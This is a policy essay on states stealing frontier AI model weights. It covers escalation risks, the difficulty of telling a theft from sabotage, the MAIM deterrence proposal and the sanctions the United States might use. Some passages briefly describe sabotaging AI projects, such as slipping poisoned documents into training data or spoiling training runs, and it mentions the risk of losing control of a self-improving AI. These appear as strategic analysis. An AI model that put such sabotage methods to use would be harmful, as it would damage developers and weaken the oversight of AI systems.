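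One argument for restraint is that the victim still has its model, researchers and data centres, and the theft has hurt nobody. Voters see no damage, so a president who wanted to use force would have to explain why a copied file justified the risk of war. Few governments would call the copying itself a use of force, and retaliation could not recover the weights.

Retaliation could, however, make the stolen weights harder to use. The thief would need very large data centres to run the model on a large scale, and the victim could try to disable them. This seems the most plausible way for a theft to lead to a serious conflict, because the victim would be trying to prevent future harm and would have an obvious target. Attacking data centres would work least well against an intelligence service that ran only a few copies on hidden machines.

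*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, illustrates this route. Chinese agents steal a model from the leading American developer in early 2027. The president orders cyberattacks on China's main AI project, but the attacks do little damage because China has isolated the project's computers. Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan. The scenario is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how a government would behave.

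The US government does not yet seem to see its lead in AI as a matter of survival, since in January 2026 it became more willing to let Chinese companies buy advanced American AI chips. It seems unlikely to risk war over a model that freely downloadable ones might match within a year. Its view could change quickly if an AI company began to fully automate its own research.

### Telling a copy from an attack

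A defender has little way to tell theft from sabotage until large amounts of data start to leave or something breaks. A hacker who intends to copy a model and one who intends to corrupt it both have to get into the developer's network, find the weights and get permission to open them.

Ben Buchanan calls the wider problem the "cybersecurity dilemma" in his book of that name. States break into each other's networks partly to protect themselves, for example by learning what a rival is planning. The rival sees only an intruder who could do harm, so it takes precautions and may break into networks in return. Both end up feeling less secure. A state might break into an AI laboratory only to find out how far ahead the laboratory was.

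*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) examines how hacking could escalate a crisis between the United States and China. Powerful cyberattacks usually need long preparation inside the target's network, which looks very much like spying. Hackers who break in to spy can also decide later to attack. Some evidence suggests that this happened in Ukraine, where hackers caused a blackout in 2015. In a crisis, a government that found an intruder in an important system might therefore assume that an attack was coming and strike first.

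The article found that official American policy recognised the danger that a rival might mistake spying for preparation for an attack. Chinese writings acknowledged that it is hard to tell a cyberattack from the preparation for one, but did not discuss how this might lead to escalation. The evidence was thin, particularly on the Chinese side, because the two countries had not had a military crisis since they developed these capabilities. It concluded only that the risk could not be dismissed.

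Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, explained that leaders may have to decide how to respond before investigators can work out what a piece of malware does. Even if investigators establish that it can only spy, the intruder could use the same vulnerability to install something destructive until the defenders find and fix it. Acton was writing about nuclear command systems, where misjudging an intrusion could be catastrophic. The same mistake would be less dangerous at an AI laboratory, unless the armed forces depend on its models.

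Data leaving the network is the best clue that an intruder came to steal a model rather than sabotage it. A company that saw terabytes slowly going out could reasonably conclude that the aim was theft. Sabotage might leave no such trace, because an intruder could slip a few hundred documents into the training data and leave. Even after expelling a thief, the company would have to check whether anyone had altered the model, and it might never be sure. A government could therefore respond to possible sabotage when the intruder had only copied the model.

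A state that wanted only the weights might face the response that the victim had planned for an attack, and it could not easily prove that it had no other aim. The danger is greatest in a crisis, which is also when intelligence services most want information about the other side.

### How Volt Typhoon was judged

American officials concluded that Volt Typhoon, the Chinese campaign inside American infrastructure, was preparing for sabotage partly because its targets had few secrets worth stealing. Officials say the aim is to be able to disrupt power grids and water treatment plants if China invades Taiwan, according to Defense One's *Trump says he and Xi talked US, Chinese cyberattacks, spying* (2026). In February 2024, American agencies reported that the group had kept access to some victims for at least five years.

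*Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), published by the European think tank Interface, sets out seven "red flags", signs that an operation deserves a firm response. It draws on interviews and a workshop with cybersecurity practitioners and researchers. One red flag is placing malware or keeping access in civilian infrastructure to disrupt it later. Interface considers Volt Typhoon more aggressive than political spying, which governments largely tolerate.

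Most thefts of weights would probably be tolerated. Interface treats break-ins at defence contractors and research institutions as closer to ordinary intelligence gathering, as long as the intruder does not prepare to destroy anything. An AI company resembles these targets more than it resembles a waterworks. The theft would seem more escalatory if the thief left behind a tool that could wipe the company's systems. Another red flag is losing control of an operation, for example by leaving hacking tools where criminals can find them. By the same logic, a state that stole a model and then let it leak could expect a harsher reaction than one that kept it secure.

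The American response to Volt Typhoon was still restrained. Officials issued public warnings and helped companies look for the intruders. With a court's permission, the FBI removed malware from hundreds of routers the group had hijacked to hide its location. Preparing to cut off Americans' water and electricity did not lead to an armed response, so Chinese leaders have little reason to expect one for copying a model's weights.

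### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists want governments to treat a rival's AI programme as a potential threat to their survival. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that tries should expect others to sabotage its project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already exists because AI projects are so easy to disrupt.

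The paper gives an example of the steps a state might take against a dangerous project, starting with the mildest.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Deleting code, cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants |
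| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats against targets unrelated to AI |

This puts the theft of weights one step above espionage, alongside sabotage. International lawyers and Interface would mostly put it a step lower, with espionage, because copying damages nothing. A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, an article criticising the paper, offers one possible justification for the higher placement. The commenter, who had apparently worked on the paper, calls stealing weights "arguably a type of maiming attack" because it narrows the gap between the two states. On this view, the seriousness of an act depends on how much it changes the balance of power.

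If governments adopted this view, they would take weight theft more seriously than they take spying now, but they would also give thieves an excuse. Theft is one of the milder ways on the MAIM ladder to stop a rival from dominating the world, so a Chinese official could present it as a responsible alternative to bombing a data centre.

### Whether a theft would calm rivals or alarm them

A state that can steal its rival's best model has less reason to attack the laboratory that made it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, warn that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' development or stealing their best models. Wildeford and Delaney, two AI policy researchers, expected theft to help China keep up with the United States even if Chinese industry could not do so on its own.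 If they are right, perfect security for American weights would be risky, because it would leave rivals with only more violent ways to close the gap.

The victim, however, would see the theft as the loss of an advantage it had paid for, and might respond by developing its next model faster and with less testing. The theft would also let a second government start an intelligence recursion, adding another chance that someone loses control of one. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold pointed out that MAIM relies on states spying on each other's AI projects, and that little separates watching a rival's progress from stealing secrets to get there first. A spy with enough access to judge a model's capabilities may also have enough access to steal it.

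The balance of computing power probably decides which effect is stronger. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so a stolen American model would bring it closer without putting it ahead. Washington would have reason to be angry but not to panic. If the thief had more computing power than the victim, a theft could turn its small deficit into a lead, and the victim might feel it had to act at once.

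This argument for tolerating theft also depends on nobody else stealing the weights. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to keep weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors, who might use them to make biological weapons. A laboratory would need defences strong enough to stop criminals but weak enough for a major intelligence service to get through. The leading laboratories may be near that level now, but nobody could deliberately keep them there for long, because AI is making weaker attackers more capable. Once a state had copied the weights, who else could get them would also depend on that state's security.

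### Red lines and visibility

Wildeford and Delaney's main objection to MAIM is that AI development has no clear equivalent of a nuclear launch. Laboratories improve their models gradually, and no single step obviously justifies an attack. They also doubt that a threat to attack data centres would be credible, because the attacker would have to fear the response. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China's leaders might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear retaliation.

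Arnold objected that states can count chips and photograph data centres but cannot easily observe a better algorithm. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them. A state might miss such an advance and act too late, or misread a harmless cloud-computing project and sabotage it. Arnold thought both mistakes would be more likely if work were spread across many laboratories and sites.

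Researchers at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, also argued that a state loses about as much by giving up an AI project as by having a rival destroy it, so the threat of destruction might not persuade the state to stop.

In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja proposed the start of an intelligence recursion as a red line. They expected the recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it. They also argued that deterrence can work without a precise threshold, since the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has shut down the grid with a cyberattack. They said MAIM does not depend on attribution, because sabotage stops a project whether or not anyone knows who did it.

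The power grid is a weaker example than they suggest. Volt Typhoon's hackers got into parts of it, so the vague American threat did not prevent China from preparing an attack. The threat may have prevented the attack itself, but China has had no reason so far to carry one out.

A state could draw a clearer red line against theft than against a level of AI progress, because weights have either left a company's control or they have not. Wildeford and Delaney's problem of small steps therefore mostly disappears. But a theft is even harder to see than a new algorithm, since the thief can run the model in secret. A government also has to know who took a model before it can punish the thief or disable the stolen copy, whereas it can sabotage a rival's known data centre without tracing anything.

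### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI, though Voice of America reported that no written statement included this. Model theft does not appear in any of these public descriptions.

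The incident channel could still reduce the risk of misreading an intrusion. In 2020, *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* listed the lack of a crisis channel for cyberspace as one factor that made a misunderstanding between the two countries more likely. If American officials found Chinese hackers inside an AI laboratory during a crisis, they could use the new channel to demand that the hackers leave, before anyone assumed that sabotage was under way. Beijing would probably deny involvement, but if the hackers then left, Washington would have some reason to think that China did not want a fight.

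Such channels work best for accidents, which both sides want to prevent. China would gain nothing by reporting its own theft, and it might stop answering if Washington used the channel mainly to make accusations. The United States warned Moscow over a special hotline in 2016, so a government can send this kind of message, but people still disagree about whether the warning had any effect.

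## What a credible threat against weight theft would require

A warning over a hotline is worth little unless the government sending it has already decided what it will do next. In July 2026 researchers from RAND, the AI security company Irregular and several other organisations urged the US government to decide this before a theft, and to announce part of its decision.

### A proposal for an AI deterrence strategy

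Gekker and colleagues set out 18 priorities for AI security. Their tables rank a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important. Fourteen workshop participants, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society, scored each priority from one to five. The researchers then converted the scores so that a five counted for 100 points and a four for 10. The strategy averaged 46.89, just ahead of sharing threat intelligence with AI companies, at 46.75.

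Participants could skip projects, and an average of 46.89 is arithmetically possible only if nine of them rated this one. Four of the nine must have given it a five. If one of those four had chosen a four instead, the strategy would have fallen from first place to seventh. The nine also disagreed more than participants usually did about a project. The strategy did poorly on cost-effectiveness, scoring 0.18 against 2.29 for an online library of security guidance, partly because it would take so much work. The ranking therefore shows that a few well-placed people consider the gap serious, but it does not show a consensus.

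Some of the report's authors have disclosed commercial interests. Three work at Irregular, which tests and audits AI systems for laboratories and governments. Two of them co-founded the company and own shares in it, and Irregular researchers helped design the study. The authors acknowledge that several of the recommendations, such as more security audits, could bring Irregular business. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which develops tools for monitoring AI agents. These interests matter less for the deterrence strategy, since neither company sells anything a government would need to carry it out.

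The proposed strategy combines a detailed, mostly classified policy with a short public statement. The policy would tell American agencies how to respond to different hostile acts. The statement, deliberately less specific, would warn foreign governments to expect consequences such as sanctions. Officials would write the classified policy first and derive the public statement from it, which would make a president less likely to announce a threat the agencies had no plan to carry out. Gekker and colleagues expect the strategy to make thefts rarer and less severe, but not to stop them all. They also note that no US government office is currently responsible for writing such a strategy.

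### Whether any government has adopted one

No government appears to have published a strategy of this kind. The closest American document predates the proposal. In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave security agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. The agencies may share intelligence, help vet staff and run joint security tests. The memorandum contains no penalty for a state that steals a model.

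Trump also rescinded an earlier memorandum, which Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* identifies as the one President Biden signed in October 2024. Gekker and colleagues had cited Biden's memorandum as proof that protecting American AI from foreign spies was official policy. Trump's memorandum still supports that aim.

A secret policy may exist. Trump ordered a classified annex to his memorandum, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the administration had not released its framework for AI models. But a secret threat can deter Beijing only if someone has told Beijing about it. On 30 November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, still urged Washington to treat the laboratories' security as a national responsibility rather than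 a private business decision.

The public threats have been vague. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could impose sanctions over the "theft" of American models, according to International Business Times' *American AI Companies Have Accused Chinese Counterparts Of Stealing* (2026). He was responding to complaints about distillation, and Chinese officials had to guess whether the United States would follow through.

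### What would trigger the penalty, and what would end it

Washington could punish an attempted theft, a confirmed copy or the use of a copy. Punishing attempts would in theory deter the most, because even a failed theft would be punished, but a president who promised to punish every attempt would soon break the promise. Intelligence services probe important companies all the time, and a company that catches an intruder early may never learn what the intruder wanted. Punishing use would be the easiest to explain to the public, for example if the model turned up in a Chinese product, but that might take a year or never happen.

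A confirmed theft of the weights is the most natural trigger for punishment, but Washington should not impose the whole penalty at once. If it did, the thief would have nothing more to lose by handing the model to companies or letting it leak. Washington could respond to an attempted theft with a private warning and to a successful one with sanctions, and keep its harshest measures for a state that spreads the stolen model or uses it in an attack.

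The evidence a government needs depends on how it responds. Prosecutors have to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt, but a government can expel a diplomat without giving a reason. To add a company to the Entity List, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it threatens American security or foreign policy interests, according to Just Security. A classified policy could set the level of confidence required for each response, so that agencies don't wait for courtroom proof when they don't need it.

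The State Department, the Treasury, the Commerce Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would all have a say in how to respond to a theft, and the president would probably settle any serious case. Automatic penalties would leave the president nothing to bargain with, so a compromise would be to require a decision but not a penalty. Agencies might have 30 days to bring the president possible responses, and a president who chose none of them would have to record why. That would make it harder for a case to lapse because nobody wanted to raise it during trade talks.

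Ending the penalty is harder, because the thief cannot prove that it has deleted every copy. For distillation, Just Security suggests easing the pressure once Chinese companies make verifiable commitments to stop the practice and dismantle their networks of fraudulent accounts. American developers could partly check this by watching their own traffic. After a theft of weights, Washington would also need terms it can observe, such as no new break-ins at AI companies and no public release of the model. The simplest penalty may be one that lasts two years and restarts if investigators trace another theft to the same state. An indefinite penalty would give the thief little reason to behave better.

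### Companies that would rather keep quiet

The government cannot respond to a theft it doesn't know about, and a company that discovers one may prefer not to report it, because disclosure could frighten customers, bring lawsuits and give investigators access to its systems. In the earlier example, the thief faces a penalty with a probability of 0.12. If companies report only half of the thefts they detect, that probability falls to 0.06, and the penalty needed to deter the theft doubles from about 208 to 417.

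Gekker and colleagues want a strategy to set out what companies must do and what help the government promises in return. Companies might have to report a suspected theft confidentially within a few days, and the government could promise not to use the report against them in court and to consult them before going public. Current American plans are voluntary. Trump's partnerships are for willing companies, and *After Mythos*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, proposes that the NSA offer frontier developers and data centres help with detecting threats. That help would still be useful, because the NSA might find evidence of a theft on a foreign network before the laboratory noticed anything.

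The law does little to help the government share information with companies. The Center for Data Innovation, writing about distillation, found no systematic mechanism for the government to share intelligence with the companies under attack. According to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that uncertainty about antitrust law was also limiting what companies shared with each other about distillation. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission reassured companies that they could legitimately share cybersecurity information. The agencies could issue a similar statement about AI at almost no expense.

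### The responses compared

The ratings in this table are judgements, drawn mostly from how Washington has used each measure in the past.

| Response | Cost to the thief | Cost to the punisher | Speed | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expulsions | Low, unless embassy staff took part | Low: similar expulsions in return | Days | High |
| Criminal charges | Low for officers, high for contractors | Low to moderate: reveals evidence | Months or years | High for charges, low for arrests |
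| Targeted sanctions | Low for a spy agency, high for a trading company | Moderate | Weeks | Mixed |
| Entity List additions | High for companies that need American technology | Moderate to high | Weeks in law, longer in practice | Low during the trade truce |
| Tighter chip controls | High, spread across an industry | High: lost sales, possible retaliation | Days to impose, months to hurt | Moderate |
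| Cyber operations | Uncertain | Lost access, risk of escalation | Days with access, otherwise months | Low against data centres |
| Action with allies | Adds to the other measures | Low in money, high in effort | Weeks or months | High for statements, lower for sanctions |

Expelling embassy staff makes sense when an intelligence officer at the embassy recruited an employee to steal the weights, because it removes people who might recruit another. It would barely affect hackers working from China, so in that case it would mainly show that Washington was willing to blame the Chinese state.

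Judging by the record since 2014, criminal charges are a weak threat to military hackers but a stronger one to contractors. Their main drawback is that prosecutors reveal evidence, from which later thieves may learn what to avoid.

Washington could impose sanctions under the order that Obama signed in 2015 and later presidents kept, which covers hacking that takes economic resources for commercial advantage. An intelligence service that stole a model only for spying might fall outside that description, so a new order written for AI would make the threat clearer. Just Security proposes one for distillation that would let the president freeze the property of individual executives and engineers before acting against a whole company. Full sanctions on a leading Chinese developer would also hurt American companies that have built products on its free models, because they would have to find out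 whether they could keep using them.

Adding a company to the Entity List is a suitable penalty when a state steals a model and shares it with that company. Doing so would risk retaliation over minerals and require American cloud providers to screen their customers more carefully. Chinese officials have reason to doubt this threat because Washington has held back more than 100 approved additions.

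Chip controls hurt more, and Washington can impose them within days, as it did in November 2026. But as with distillation, a Chinese official may doubt that refraining from theft would bring any relief from them.

A cyber operation could disable the hackers' servers or disrupt a data centre running the stolen model, if American agencies already had access to the right machines. Deleting one copy would achieve little if the thief had made others. Chinese officials could also reasonably doubt that an American president would risk retaliation against American data centres over a theft.

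Allies can make most of these measures more effective, especially chip controls, because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the machines that chip factories need. But allied governments would want to see evidence, and some of their countries trade heavily with China. The Center for Data Innovation noted that existing law provides no diplomatic framework for a joint response to distillation, so Washington would have to persuade each government separately.

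None of these responses is severe, quick and believable at the same time, so a credible policy would combine several. Washington could expel officials within days, sanction the contractor within weeks and hold the heavier measures back. Just Security recommends a similar sequence for distillation, arguing that starting with the harshest sanction risks retaliation and gives up leverage.

### Limiting the computing power

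Unlike the other responses, measures that restrict computing power can reduce what the stolen model is worth. A criminal charge doesn't affect how well the model works, whereas a shortage of chips limits how widely the thief can run it. Khawam (2026) makes a related point about open-weight models in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Developers who publish a model's weights lose control of the files, but export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

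China is vulnerable to such controls. According to a Federal Reserve analysis that Just Security cites, the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity in October 2025 and China had 14%.

Suppose 70 of the model's 100 units of value come from running it across the thief's economy, and 30 from running a few copies in an intelligence service. If chip controls halve the economic part, the model is worth 65. The thief's expected gain falls from 25 to 14.5, and the penalty needed to deter the theft falls from 208 to about 121. Controls already in force have this effect even if nobody detects the theft.

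Washington cannot threaten to impose a control that it already uses, so it has to choose how much to restrict now, which makes every theft less valuable, and how much to hold back for a thief it catches. Controls can also be evaded. A senior American official said in February 2026 that the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. Controls would also barely hinder an intelligence service that runs only a few copies of a stolen model.

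### An invented case

Suppose an American laboratory discovers in May that an intruder probably copied its best model's weights in January. The laboratory keeps its logs for 90 days, so the records of the copying are gone. American agencies suspect a contractor working for a Chinese ministry, with moderate confidence. In American intelligence reports, "moderate confidence" means the information is credible and plausible but not good enough for a firmer judgement.

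The thief has already had the model for four months. No penalty can undo that advantage, and free models may have caught up by now. The most urgent tasks are to protect the next model, which the same intruder may be able to steal, and to check whether anyone has tampered with the current one. The laboratory should tell the government at once, remove the intruder and warn other developers, and the FBI could try to seize the hackers' servers. They can do all this without knowing which state was responsible.

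Officials then have to decide whether to punish China. Suppose they see an 80% chance that the intruder took the weights and a 65% chance that they have the right culprit. If the two judgements are independent, there is a 52% chance that both are correct. Suppose sanctions on the ministry would be worth 10 units to Washington if both were correct, but a wrong accusation and the resulting trade dispute would do 20 units of harm if either was wrong. The expected result is a loss of 4.4 units, so Washington should wait.

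Stricter checks on who rents American chips abroad might also gain 10 units if the suspicion is right but lose only 3 if it is wrong, for an expected gain of about 3.8. Officials could defend such checks as a precaution without publicly accusing anyone, and could relax them later. They could also sanction the contractor alone if the evidence against it was stronger than that against the ministry.

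Washington could meanwhile raise the matter privately with Beijing, perhaps through the new channel for AI incidents, and explain how it would respond if the intrusions continued. Investigators should also keep the case open. If evidence from an informant later raised both probabilities to 90%, the chance that both were correct would be 81%, and sanctions on the ministry would have an expected gain of 4.3. The stolen model might be obsolete by then, but the sanctions could still discourage the theft of its successor.

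A policy written in advance would have saved time in May, though it would not have helped anyone notice the intruder in January. The laboratory would have known whom to call, and agencies would have known that they could take some responses if the weights had probably been copied, without waiting for proof.

### Clear and ambiguous red lines

A public red line may encourage a rival to do anything short of crossing it. If Washington forbade only the theft of frontier weights, a Chinese service might conclude that it could safely take training methods, or models slightly behind the frontier. Interface illustrates the problem with a UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure. German law counts only some hospitals as critical, so someone reading the norm literally could think that attacking a smaller one was acceptable. Washington could avoid most of this problem by stating that it might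 also punish thefts the red line doesn't cover.

Gekker and colleagues warn that calling AI models strategic assets could advertise both their value and their vulnerability. This objection is weaker than it was a few years ago, because newspapers have since reported that leading laboratories cannot reliably keep out state hackers. Foreign intelligence services would therefore learn little from a public statement.

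A more serious risk is that a threat binds the government that makes it. In 2012 President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. After a sarin attack killed hundreds of people the following year, he did not order the strikes he had threatened. The threat achieved something, since Syria agreed to give up its declared chemical weapons, but critics saw the episode as proof that American warnings were empty. A president who announced severe sanctions for weight theft and then withheld them to protect a trade truce would similarly make later threats less credible.

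A vague threat avoids that embarrassment but may not be believed. Interface found that state hackers rarely try to follow international norms fully but do weigh political costs and the risk of retaliation, and they cannot weigh a cost that nobody has described. The best compromise is probably for Washington to announce that it will respond whenever it concludes that a state has copied a frontier model, without saying how. It should promise only as much as a president would carry out during a trade truce, since a modest response that China expects may deter it more than a severe one it doubts.

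American spying would make even a carefully worded red line harder to defend. In his June memorandum, Trump also told the intelligence agencies to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies" that threaten American interests. He did not mention stealing weights, but Chinese officials could easily read the order that way. Washington could offer to leave Chinese models alone if China did the same for American ones, much as both countries promised in 2015 not to steal commercial secrets. American agencies would then lose one way of learning about the technology Trump told them to watch.
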